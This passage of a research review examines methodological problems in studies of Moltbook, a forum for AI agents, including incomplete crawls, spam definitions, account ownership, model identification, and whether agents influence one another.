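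The time of day at which agents post is another example. Zhang and colleagues, using nine days of the Observatory Archive, found clear daily rhythms that they linked to the owners' time zones. Gautam and colleagues, using 78 days of the same archive, found that posts were spread almost evenly around the clock and took this as a sign of automation. No hour had more than 5.34% of posts, so the six busiest hours had at most about 32%. Price and colleagues report 54.8% for the six busiest hours in their twelve-day sample. Owners may have been more involved at launch, or a few bursts of posting may dominate a short sample. Either way, the claim that agents keep human hours is much safer for the first two weeks than for the forum in general.

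Other findings also changed when the data covered a longer period. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, comments per post followed a power law only at launch, and the distribution of thread depth later went from one peak to two.

A rate can also stay steady while the accounts behind it change. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, the longer record made some accounts look less regular, which lowered the share classed as autonomous by 4.7 percentage points. New accounts raised it by 4.6 points, so the overall share barely changed, even though 474 of the 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous posted nothing more.

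A sudden change in a corpus may come from how the data was collected. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that daily comments fell from a peak of 2.2 million in early February to fewer than 10,000 on February 11–12, while posts surged. They attribute the shift to changes in the forum's instruction files. But a crawler that couldn't keep up with the comments would produce a similar drop, so it would be worth checking the stored comments against the totals the API reports for each post.

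### Which accounts to count

The 184,909 active agents in De Marzo and colleagues' data are about 12% of the 1.5 million registered accounts that the site claimed early on, and about 6% of the almost 2.9 million it claimed in June. Many accounts may belong to the same owner, so neither registration total can be taken as a count of independent participants.

Even among active accounts, the choice of denominator matters a great deal. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* counted 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by the end of July. Of these, 179,651 had posted but only 45,507 had commented. The crawl's 17.7 million comments can therefore support three very different averages:

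| Accounts in the denominator | Number | Comments per account |
|---|---|---|
| Registered (the site's claim in June) | almost 2.9 million | about 6 |
| Posted or commented | 183,565 | 97 |
| Commented at least once | 45,507 | 390 |

The first average makes it look as if agents hardly talk, and the last as if they talk constantly. Three-quarters of the accounts in the middle average never commented, so it doesn't describe a typical agent either. The share of active accounts that ever commented (25%) is more informative about typical behavior than any of these averages.

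Mukherjee and colleagues advise against limiting a study to verified accounts (those whose owners have claimed them through X) to exclude fakes, because both verified and unverified accounts can take part in coordinated campaigns, and dropping the unverified ones would bias the sample. Verification is also weak evidence that an account is independent, since one person can verify several agents.

### Spam filters

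Researchers agree that Moltbook contains a lot of spam but define it very differently. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), a study of Moltbook's first seven weeks, excluded whole submolts as spam, while most other teams judged individual posts.

| Source | What counts as spam or gets excluded | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Brach and colleagues | Texts with heavy repetition, slurs or extreme length | Under 0.01% of text fields |
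| De Marzo and colleagues | Posts flooded with repetitive comments from few accounts | 0.8% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Posts with the forum's own spam flag | 10.0% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Posts whose author used the same title more than once | 14.3% |
| *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* | Posts matching spam keywords | 18.6% |
| *Do AI Agents Gossip?* | Five token-minting submolts, and any with fewer than one comment per 20 posts | 21.1% |

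The periods differ, but the definitions probably account for most of the range. Filters based on different definitions also remove different content. De Marzo and colleagues' filter removes less than 1% of posts but about half of the comments, so the average comments per post fall from 4.7 to about 2.3. A filter for duplicate titles could remove many more posts and leave the flooded threads untouched.

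The rule in *Do AI Agents Gossip?* discards submolts with almost no conversation, which is reasonable for studying conversation but not for measuring how much agents converse, because it removes the quietest communities before counting. It also removes only whole submolts, so it misses token transactions posted in the submolts it keeps. The rule removed 449,161 of the study's 2.13 million posts. If 62.8% of the 2.13 million were token transactions, as *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found in a corpus of similar size, at least 880,000 of them remain among the 1.68 million posts that the study calls conversational.

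Excluding particular accounts can change a result as much as excluding posts. Mukherjee and colleagues looked at posts that drew at least five agents within ten minutes, which they treat as a sign of coordination. These posts appeared in their snapshots of the forum's feeds 243% more often than similar posts. When the researchers excluded accounts linked to running the platform, the difference fell by more than half, to 105%, which is still large.

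### What a corpus paper should report

Researchers can't recover posts that disappeared before anyone copied them, but they can make it much easier to compare rates between studies. A paper that describes or uses a Moltbook corpus should report:

- **When the crawler ran.** The dates of the posts are not enough. Readers also need the usual delay before the crawler first saw a post, and the time of its last visit.
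- **How many comments are missing.** The API gives a total for each post, so a paper can report the stored share both overall and for large threads.
- **What disappeared.** This means keeping the forum's spam and deletion flags, revisiting a sample of posts, and reporting how many had gone and how many of those were not obvious spam.
- **Who is in the denominator.** Separate counts of registered, posting and commenting accounts let readers recalculate any average.
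- **The exact filter.** *Do AI Agents Gossip?* printed the database query that defines its exclusions, so others can apply the same rule. The main results should appear both with and without the filter.
- **Weekly counts for rare content.** A paper that reports 0.2% hostile posts should give the number of hostile posts and the total for each week, so that a study covering other dates can compare the weeks they share.

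## Who or what wrote each post

A corpus that met every item on that list would still link each post only to an account. Asking who wrote a post can mean asking whether a person or a program produced the words, which owner runs the account, which language model generated the text, or what instructions the model was following.

Suppose an account posts that it dreads being switched off. A person may have typed it as a joke. If a model wrote it, the post could reflect a request from the owner, a line in the persona file or a tendency of that model. If one owner runs fifty accounts that all post this sort of thing, their posts are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

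No public corpus fully answers any of the four questions.

| Question | What public corpora offer | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Person or program? | Posting times, which sometimes prove automation | How the text came about |
| Which owner? | An X handle, if someone has claimed the account | Owners of unclaimed accounts; links between one person's handles |
| Which model? | The names that a minority of agents give | A reliable label for any post |
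| Which instructions? | Old copies of the forum's own files | Persona files, owners' messages and owners' own checklists |

Some researchers treat the first question as settled. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says that there are no human users in the interaction loop. Harlan Stewart, who traced some of the viral screenshots, more realistically described the posts to Fortune (2026) as a mix of human writing, AI writing and a "middle thing" in which a person's prompt guides the topic and AI supplies the words. Some forums acknowledge the problem. In *Bulletin live*, the front page of a small personal message board for agents, Harper warns that an agent's name, biography and model are self-described.

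### Who could post

An API key proves only that whoever is posting has the key. In Moltbook's first days, outsiders could get every key on the site. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz researchers, browsing like ordinary visitors, found a database credential within minutes in code that the site sent to every browser. Such a credential is harmless if the database limits what visitors can read and change, but Moltbook had set no limits. The researchers could read the keys of all 1.5 million agents, along with 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone with those keys could have posted as any agent, including the most famous ones.

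Moltbook blocked access to the keys at 23:29 UTC on January 31. An hour later, Wiz found that outsiders could still rewrite any existing post, and changed one to prove it. Moltbook fixed this at 00:44 on February 1. A rewritten post would have kept the original account's name, so a crawler that collected it afterwards would have credited the new text to the wrong author. The TrustAIRLab corpus, which ends on January 31, comes almost entirely from this period. Wiz describes no tampering beyond its own test, and outsiders probably altered few posts. But the record isn't enough to rule out tampering with any particular post, including the famous ones.

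Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI, so anyone could register an account and post by hand without stealing a key, as Reece Rogers did for Wired.

In February, Moltbook added a puzzle to keep people out. It is a short arithmetic problem about lobsters, garbled with stray punctuation and random capitals. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the poster has five minutes to answer, and ten failures lead to suspension. A person can easily solve a problem like 23 times 5 in that time. The developer of *moltbook-verify*, a free program on PyPI that solves the puzzles automatically, makes the same point and claims that the puzzle mostly stops small models running on owners' own computers.

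In *aCAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined five similar tests from independent developers and concluded that a simple script could pass all of them by forwarding the challenge to a language model. The same method should work on Moltbook, where a person could write a post and have a chatbot solve the puzzle. Xu and colleagues propose a stricter test in which the visitor must make several web requests in the right order, using information from earlier steps, faster than a person can. That would stop simple scripts and people working by hand. It still wouldn't establish who wrote a post, because an agent could pass the test and then publish its owner's text word for word.

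### How many owners there are

Wiz found about 17,000 owners in the database, or one for every 88 registered agents, and concluded that the forum was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio alone doesn't show this, because Moltbook had no limit on registrations. A few people running a simple loop could have created most of the accounts, while nearly everyone else had one or two.

The ratio may also compare two different groups. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that a program can register an account with a single request, and that a person then verifies it by email and a post on X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes the link to a person as optional. Unclaimed accounts would count towards the 1.5 million but might have no owner among the 17,000.

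In June the site listed 2,895,874 agents, of which 206,839 (7.1%) were verified. If the share was the same in January, which is only a guess, the 17,000 owners had about six verified agents each, and about 1.4 million accounts had no known owner.

Registrations had almost stopped by then. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) recorded 2,852,409 registered agents on March 3, a week before Meta bought the forum, and the June total was 1.5% higher. The number of verified agents also changed little under Meta, from over 200,000 in April to 206,839 in June. That is close to the 184,909 active agents that De Marzo and colleagues counted, but these aren't necessarily the same agents, since accounts can post without being verified and some verified accounts may never post.

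Even the verified total can overstate the number of people behind the agents. Moltbook allows one agent per person but enforces this through X accounts, and one person can have several accounts. *Behavioral Determinants* also mentions online reports of agents creating other agents that could pass verification.

### What shared owners do to a sample

Accounts owned by the same person are likely to behave alike, since they may have the same model, similar persona files and the same purpose. A person's tenth account therefore adds less statistical information than the first.

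Suppose that each owner has m accounts, and that some trait, such as how often an account mentions consciousness, has variance σ² across accounts and correlation r between two accounts with the same owner. The average over one owner's accounts then has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. Averaging over all n/m owners reduces this to σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. If the n accounts were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The sample is therefore worth only

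n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent accounts. With n = 1.5 million, m = 88 and r = 0.3, the denominator is 27.1, and the 1.5 million accounts are worth about 55,000. If r were 0.05, they would be worth about 280,000. If every owner's accounts behaved identically (r = 1), they would be worth 17,000, the number of owners.

The 0.3 is an assumption. Researchers could estimate r for claimed accounts because the Observatory Archive includes owners' X handles. They would still miss unclaimed accounts and could not tell when several handles belong to the same owner.

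A sample equivalent to 55,000 independent accounts is still large, and the correction makes margins of error only about five times wider. Unequal ownership could shrink the effective sample much further. If 16,900 of the 17,000 owners had one account each and the other 100 had 14,831 each, the average would still be 88 accounts per owner, but a randomly chosen account would typically belong to a fleet of almost 15,000. The m in the formula would then be the average fleet size taken over accounts rather than owners, about 14,660. With r still at 0.3, the 1.5 million accounts would be equivalent to about 340 independent ones.

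Agents with different owners may still run on the same model, which further reduces independence. Suppose that four models each power a quarter of the agents, and that two agents on the same model have a correlation of just 0.05 even if their owners differ. The sample is then equivalent to at most 1/(0.05 × 0.25) = 80 independent agents, however many accounts it includes. More accounts would improve estimates for those four models but provide little information about a fifth.

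A researcher who only wants to know what share of Moltbook's posts mention religion can count them without knowing who owns the accounts. Researchers need to correct for ownership when they make claims that go beyond the forum, such as claims about what AI agents in general tend to do when they meet.

### Why the model usually stays unknown

Asking an agent which model it runs on is unreliable, because models often get this wrong. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) found that 25 models, when asked to identify themselves, gave their exact name in 8% of replies and a wrong one in 35.6%. A Moltbook agent may do better if its owner's files name the model, but readers of the forum can't tell whether the files do.

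Most agents don't name a model. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, searched the introductory posts of 10,465 agents for model names. They report finding a label for 35.1% of the agents, but most of those labels were "OpenClaw", which is the software rather than the model. Only about 12% of the agents mentioned a model. Of these, 1,014 mentioned Claude, 82 Gemini and 35 GPT.

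Lin, Chang and colleagues tested whether a single model was responsible for how much individual agents' use of language varied over time. They compared 82 agents that mentioned Claude, 110 that mentioned only OpenClaw and 446 that mentioned neither. Agents in all three groups varied by similar amounts, which the researchers took as evidence that no single model was responsible. But the groups don't represent three different models. If most of the agents that mentioned neither also ran on Claude, the groups would look alike even if the choice of model mattered a great deal.

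A correct label can also go out of date, because the model is a single setting in OpenClaw. An owner can change it and keep the account's name, persona file and posting history. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* notes that one agent may use several models. An account's introduction from January is therefore poor evidence of which model wrote its posts in October.

### Identifying a model from its style

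Recognising a model by how it writes is difficult because persona files also change an agent's style, sometimes more than the model does. *Behavioral Determinants* tested this on Moltbook itself in the spring with 13 OpenClaw agents, changing one part of the set-up at a time. Each agent ran for about 400 sessions over a week.

| What the researchers changed | Shortest average post or comment | Longest average post or comment |
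|---|---|---|
| Persona file (all on Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9 words | 261 words |
| Model (all with the default persona) | 92 words (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 216 words (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Operating rules (all on Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 66 words | 93 words |

Persona files also affected how argumentative the agents were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 20 phrases of disagreement, such as "however" and "I disagree", per 100 sentences, roughly twice as many as the default Gemini agent. But a Gemini agent with a contrarian persona used 33. Someone who had learned that Claude models write at length and argue a lot could easily mistake that agent for Claude.

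The experiment ran only one agent for each set-up, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The researchers also chose strongly contrasting personas, including an "Oracle" that they told to speak rarely. Subtler habits, such as punctuation or favourite phrases, might survive a change of persona. Testing this would require a training set in which many known models each wrote under many personas. Goyal and colleagues' success at identifying authors doesn't solve the problem, because their program learned to recognise accounts, and an account's style combines its model, persona and favourite subjects.

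Identification is much easier for a service that can question the agent. Yan and colleagues use multiple-choice questions with no right answer. When asked to choose an African animal, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant in 18, and Gemini 3.7 Flash picked the zebra in 17. The researchers put each question to every known model many times and recorded how often it chose each option. They then questioned an unknown agent and picked the model for which its answers were most likely. With ten questions, they identified the right model among 25 in 99.0% of cases.

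The method did worst on the kind of agent that may be most common on Moltbook. For Claude Sonnet 5 running in OpenClaw, it identified the right model only 67.1% of the time from ten answers, but 96.5% of the time from 30. Yan and colleagues think the cause is a security notice that OpenClaw adds to outside content, which may shift the model's preferences.

Moltbook already makes agents solve a lobster-themed puzzle when they post, so its operator could replace the puzzle with questions like these. Outside researchers could put such questions in a thread, but only some agents would answer, and they might copy earlier replies. The method can't work on posts already in a corpus.

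### Identifying software from network traffic

Programs also differ in how they connect to a website. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site that logged how visitors set up encrypted connections, the technical details and timing of their requests, and how they moved the mouse and typed. A simple classifier using four features from these logs distinguished six agent systems, human visitors and traditional web crawlers with 100% accuracy.

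Three of the six systems ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier could still tell them apart, so it was identifying the software around the model. The classifier would help much less on Moltbook, where most agents use OpenClaw and post through the API, which involves no mouse movements or typing on a web page.

Traffic logs might be more useful for finding shared owners. Kang and colleagues also recorded the internet address behind each request. Hundreds of accounts posting from one address would suggest a single owner, although a hosting company can also put many customers behind one address. Moltbook's operator could keep such logs, but researchers who collect posts through the API receive only the text and account data.

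### Instructions

The fourth question is the hardest to answer from outside. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the forum's instruction files, but an agent doesn't necessarily follow them. *Behavioral Determinants* replaced the forum's checklist with its own, which told each agent to find three interesting posts, comment, upvote, follow other agents and post "if inspired". It also woke the agents every 20 minutes instead of every 30, the forum's interval. Anyone who inferred these agents' instructions from the archived files would get them wrong, and nothing in the public record would reveal the mistake.

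### Rates from an unknown mixture

Any rate calculated from a corpus is an average over an unknown mixture of models. Suppose 0.1% of model A's posts and 1% of model B's are hostile to people. If A writes 90% of the forum's posts and B writes the rest, the overall rate is 0.19%. If A's share falls to 50%, the rate rises to 0.55%, although neither model has changed.

The overall rate can rise while every model improves. If both models' rates fell by a fifth, to 0.08% and 0.8%, during the same shift to equal shares, the forum's rate would still more than double, from 0.19% to 0.44%. To a researcher without model labels, agents would appear to be growing more hostile.

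The mix of models on Moltbook has almost certainly changed. Far fewer agents were active after the launch weeks, and the owners who stayed may prefer different models from those who left. If the puzzle stops small models, it changed the mix as soon as it was introduced. Developers also kept releasing new models. The spring experiment used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, and by November Yan and colleagues were testing Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

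A change in who was posting could also explain the fall in hostile posts that Li reported after the February outage. The rate would have dropped if the owners of a few prolific hostile accounts never entered their new keys. Comparing the same accounts before and after the outage would test this explanation, though it would not detect whether any owner switched models in between.

Researchers who run their own agents can answer all four questions for every post those agents write. For example, a team at Columbia University chose the models for the 13 agents in *Behavioral Determinants*, wrote their instructions and activated each of them about 400 times in a week. A public corpus would show none of this, and the agents would look like any other accounts.

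## Whether agents influence one another

The three interpretations of Moltbook differ most over what happens after one agent reads another's post. If the forum is a society, the post should sometimes change how the reader behaves later. If agents are autocompleting text, the reader may respond to the post but will then behave as before. If owners are steering the agents, lasting changes in behavior should mostly follow the owners' decisions.

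Agents that interact often resemble one another, but influence is only one possible reason. For example, two agents that keep meeting in the same threads may both write about losing their memory. One may have picked up the subject from the other. Or their persona files may both mention philosophy, which led them to the same threads. Sociologists call this tendency of similar individuals to associate homophily. The agents may also have the same instructions, or run on the same model, which tends to produce posts about memory in any thread. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reprints OpenClaw's default persona file, which includes the line about waking up fresh each session. That line could prompt posts about memory from any agent whose owner leaves the file unchanged.

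Shared instructions and shared models can also affect which agents meet. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63.4% of posts were in m/general, and that every posting example in the 41 archived instruction files named that submolt. Token-minting scripts also filled much of m/general, and without cryptocurrency spam its share would have been about 23%. In the experiment with 13 agents, four differed only in their model. Over a week, the agents on GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only in m/general, while the agent on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in five submolts and the one on Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote in six. With one agent per model, some of this difference may be chance, but a model could plausibly affect both what an agent writes and which agents it meets.

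### Why network data cannot separate influence from similarity

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey's example inspired him. Or the same thrill-seeking streak might have led them both to jump and, earlier, to become friends through a love of roller coasters. They could also both be standing on a bridge that is falling down. The difference matters for intervention, because restraining Joey helps keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

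Their central result is that records of who is linked to whom, and who did what when, generally can't separate influence from homophily on an unrecorded trait. If Ian and Joey are friends, and friends tend to share a trait that affects their behaviour, then what Joey did in the past is evidence about Joey's trait and therefore about Ian's. It will then predict what Ian does next, even if Ian never notices it.

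Agents that link mostly to similar agents can seem to influence one another even when they don't. Suppose half of the agents on a forum have a philosophical persona and write about consciousness in 60% of their posts, while the other half do so in 10%. Each agent has 80% of its links with agents of its own type, and no agent influences another. If an agent's neighbour has just written about consciousness, there is a 46% chance that the agent's next post will be about it too. If the neighbour wrote about something else, the chance is 29%. A researcher who couldn't see the personas might well mistake this difference for influence.

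Controlling for the agent's own earlier posts doesn't solve the problem, because they are only a rough guide to its persona. Using the direction of the link doesn't solve it either. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence would probably make Joey's past predict Ian's behaviour better than the reverse, but the same asymmetry can appear without influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with no influence between them and found it in about 77% of 5,000 runs. This is discouraging for Moltbook, where researchers may be tempted to use the same test because nearly all links run one way.

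Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, people copied their neighbours' choices at random, and most of their neighbours shared their social type. Choices soon became correlated with social type, although type had no effect on choice. Similarly, if agents running on the same model mostly read each other, a habit that spread by copying could look like a trait of the model.

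Agents may still influence one another. Shalizi and Thomas note that the problem would disappear if researchers could measure all the traits that affect behaviour, or all those that affect who links to whom. On Moltbook, the obvious candidates are the model, the persona file and the owner's instructions, but the public record includes none of these. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with ties to each other also tend to share surroundings that affect them both. Agents on Moltbook similarly share the forum's checklist and ranked feed.

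### A study that found almost no change

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* is the most direct attempt to find lasting influence on Moltbook. It covers 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments up to February 8. It defines socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any change due to ordinary drift or outside events.

The study first looked for convergence by turning each post into an embedding. The average embedding soon barely changed from one day to the next, while individual posts stayed far apart. An average over tens of thousands of posts would be stable on almost any large forum, so this is weak evidence of convergence. A more informative result is that posts stopped getting closer to their ten nearest neighbours after about three days. Even the early tightening may be an effect of volume, since a post has closer neighbours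 when there are more posts.

The study found that agents with at least ten posts generally changed little between the first half of their posts and the second. The shifts had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the forum's overall average as towards it. The most prolific agents shifted least, but this would probably happen even if they were no more stable than the others, because averages over more posts contain less noise.

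To test whether votes changed what agents wrote, the study divided each agent's history into runs of, for example, ten posts. It took the top and bottom 30% of each run by score and checked whether the next run moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones. The movement averaged zero, and shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same result. But the scores may not have distinguished the posts well enough for this test to detect an effect. In the corpus collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts have no upvotes, and when most of a run is tied at zero, the choice of top three and bottom three is close to arbitrary.

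The most informative test concerns what an agent does after it comments on a post. The study measured how similar the agent's own posts were to that post, using for example the 20 before the comment and the 20 after it, and compared the change with the change for a random post from the same day. On average, commenting made no difference. This design partly answers the objection about hidden traits, because a fixed persona or model should make the agent's posts resemble the other post equally before and after. (It would still fail if the persona led the agent towards a subject gradually.)

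The test could easily miss influence. Authors in the dataset wrote about 7.5 posts on average, so few had the 40 posts it requires, and those few probably include many scripts. If an agent took up a subject in its next post and then dropped it, averaging over 20 posts would almost erase the effect. The test also leaves out agents' later comments, although comments outnumbered posts by more than six to one.

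The study found no lasting leaders either. It ranked agents each day by PageRank, which measures how much attention an agent gets from others who themselves get attention, and the agents at the top kept changing. The top agents' share of the total also fell sharply after the first few days, but this is weaker evidence because part of the drop came from the network's growth. On January 28 there were only 19 agents, so the top ten were bound to hold over half of the total. By February 4 there were 23,262.

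The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which disagreed with each other. But 81% of posts in the study's data had comments, so agents replied to these posts unusually rarely, and the lack of replies is poor evidence about whom they would have named.

On balance, the study makes it unlikely that interaction caused large, widespread changes during the forum's first twelve days. It could have missed small effects, or effects on a minority of agents.

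### A study that found strong responses

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents to the end of February and concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. Agents with the most karma wrote about 60% of their posts after that post, compared with about 35% for agents with little karma. Of 9,214 agents, 71.0% wrote posts that were less like their self-descriptions after that post than before it.

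Agents could produce both patterns without reacting to votes. If an agent's most popular post falls at a random point in a history of n posts, the share of posts that come after it averages (n − 1)/(2n), which is 25% for an agent with two posts and 45% for an agent with ten. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, so their share would be lower even if votes had no effect. Shares would exceed one half if early posts tended to get the most votes, which is plausible on a forum that was most crowded near its launch.

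The drift away from self-descriptions is open to a similar objection. Agents often begin by introducing themselves, and Feng and colleagues found, in an analysis that didn't consider votes, that similarity to the self-description fell steadily over an agent's first seven days. Token transactions made up 57.2% of the posts they studied, and most of those date from a single day, February 9. They don't mention removing the transactions before measuring the drift. An agent that wrote a popular introduction and then began minting tokens would count as having drifted from its identity after a reward.

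Their best evidence of influence comes from the same flood of tokens. They found 886 distinct posts discussing the new token format, mbc-20, in submolts unrelated to it, and 305 of those posts complained about it. Some of the complaints appeared in submolts where nobody had posted a transaction. The format was invented on Moltbook, so a model could not have learned about it from its training data, and the agents or their owners must have come across it. Owners may have prompted some of the complaints, and 886 posts is very few out of more than a million. Still, these posts are hard to explain if agents took nothing from each other's posts.

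Feng and colleagues also call conflict contagious, because 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. But a divisive subject could make both the post and the comments hostile. Even if the post did provoke the comments, the agents could be responding only to the text in front of them, which is consistent with the autocomplete reading and would not show that any agent had become more quarrelsome.

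### Threads that authors never return to

Zerhoudi and colleagues give the bleakest picture of conversation on the forum in its first 40 days. No one commented on 59.6% of the posts. On the rest, the first comment typically arrived within 55 seconds. Among threads with comments, 85.6% had no replies to any comment, and in 91.4% the author of the post never commented.

The paper's abstract presents the last figure as the share of authors who never return, but it is the share of threads whose author never returns, so an author with many threads is counted many times. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads, according to research the paper cites. Part of the difference may come from agents that had in effect ceased to exist. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had gone silent more than two days before the data end.

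The researchers also ran a classifier trained on human debates and social media discussions to see how comments related to what they answered. It labelled 64.6% of cases as having no argumentative relation, 34.2% as support, 1.3% as rephrasing and 0.01% as conflict. The researchers describe the first group as having no connection in content. That overstates the result, because a question, a joke or thanks can respond to a post without arguing for or against it.

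The conflict figure also casts some doubt on the classifier. Feng and colleagues used a language model as the judge and counted only open antagonism, which they found in 3.6% of comments even under posts that weren't hostile. That rate is several hundred times the conflict figure. A classifier trained on human arguments may not recognise agents' politer disagreements.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that relationships are common on Moltbook. They are weaker evidence about influence, because an agent can pick up a word or an idea from a post without replying to it, and the post's author can read replies without responding.

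### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues have better causal evidence about shared instructions, from the six changes to the forum's files.

| Date (2026) | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| Feb 5 | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
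| Feb 8 | Limits on new agents' first day | Actions per new agent fell by 88% |
| Feb 14 | No crypto promotion in m/general | Crypto posts there fell by 83% |
| Feb 25 | Puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser advice on following | Daily posts rose by 160%; spam-flagged share rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About Mar 1 | New checklist that puts replies first and discourages needless posts | Daily posts fell by 48% |

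This is better evidence than a correlation between linked agents because the operator chose the dates. An agent's persona can affect which posts it comments on, but not when the checklist changes. Agents that stay on the forum usually keep their models and personas through the change, so those traits are less likely to explain a sudden shift in behaviour. Researchers can also use the new wording to predict which behaviour should change.

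The conclusion that hard limits and checklist steps take effect immediately, while general advice doesn't, fits some of the changes better than others. The first hard limit had no visible effect. The March checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which authors took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7% in the four days of data that followed. Another step on the checklist was to upvote whatever the agent enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

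The number of posts did change in March, after the checklist told agents not to post just because it had been a while. This was worded as advice, but it was in the file that agents fetch on every visit, so where an instruction appears may matter more than how firmly it is worded. Limits are different, because if the server rejects an agent's extra comments, a drop in comments shows that the server is enforcing the limit, whether or not the agent ever read the rule.

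Several other things could have produced the shifts. The researchers compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after it, but the changes were between three and eleven days apart, so the windows overlap. The week after February 5 includes both the limits on new agents and the token flood of February 9, and the flood alone would lower the share of posts with comments. On February 25 the operator both introduced the puzzle and relaxed the advice on following, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

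The March drop also followed a surge, so some of it may just be the surge ending. Daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 after February 25, then fell to 17,616, still 45% above the earlier level. The date of the new checklist is also uncertain, because the first archived copy is from March 5. Finally, an operator is most likely to act when something is unusually high, as crypto posts were in February, and that is also when it is most likely to fall anyway.

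Even after these adjustments, shared instructions are a serious alternative to influence as an explanation. Agents on thousands of machines can change their behavior in the same week because they all fetched the same instruction file. A researcher without a copy of that file could easily mistake the change for a new norm spreading from agent to agent.

Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and attribute whatever stayed the same through all six changes to the models. That doesn't follow, because unchanged persona files would also produce stable behaviour. They are also inconsistent about why agents are absent from the threads they start, attributing it in one place to a missing checklist step and listing it elsewhere as a trait of the models.

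### Why reciprocity figures differ

Reciprocity, the share of links that are returned, is a common test of whether agents form relationships. The figures for Moltbook differ by a factor of 18.

| Study | Period (2026) | Comments collected | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | Jan 27 – Jan 31 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Li | Launch – Feb 10 | 447,043 | 1.09% |
| Feng and colleagues | Jan 27 – Feb 28 | 3,156,286 | 2.9% |
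| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27 – Mar 9 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 70,145 links connect 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs have links in both directions. Those pairs are 10.9% of all connected pairs, but they account for 13,798 links, or 19.7% of the total. Measuring reciprocity by links therefore gives a rate nearly twice as high as measuring it by pairs.

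Zerhoudi and colleagues report 18,855 reciprocal pairs and 1,151,825 directed links. Dividing the pairs by the links gives 1.6%, so their reciprocity figure of 3.3% is right only if each pair counts as two returned links. Feng and colleagues describe their figure as mutual commenting between pairs. If they divided by the number of pairs, about 5.6% of directed links would be returned.

The period matters more because, as the forum grew, a few accounts began commenting on almost everyone. If ten such accounts joined the network from the first few days, and each commented on 20,000 authors who never responded, the number of links would rise from 70,145 to 270,145. Reciprocity would fall from 19.7% to 5.1%, even though none of the original agents had changed its behaviour. Missing data can lower the figure further, and Li had only about a ninth of the comments from the period.

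All four figures are low by human standards, but those standards vary too. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* cites 30–70% for some human networks, while Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30–60% for online communities and 22% for Twitter. The Twitter figure is based on who follows whom. Following someone back takes one click and lasts until it is undone, so the figure is not a fair comparison for comments.

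Comparisons between agent and human forums are more reliable when they apply the same method to both. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* examined patterns of comments among groups of three users and found that one-way, broadcast-like exchanges dominated on Moltbook, while Reddit in 2008 had more reciprocal exchanges and chains. A shortage of users who both post and comment doesn't explain the difference, since about 23% of active accounts on Moltbook had done both, compared with 20% on Reddit.

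Reciprocity in the network from the first few days was low, but roughly a hundred times higher than chance. Only 0.2% of all possible links existed, so if agents had linked at random, about 0.2% of links would have been returned. The excess doesn't necessarily mean that agents recognised one another, because busy agents are more likely to run into each other and a ranked feed can show two agents each other's posts.

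### Conventions in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, agents influence one another readily. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of the same model play a naming game. At each step, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five rounds but no mention of a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one name. For three of the models, this took about 15 rounds.

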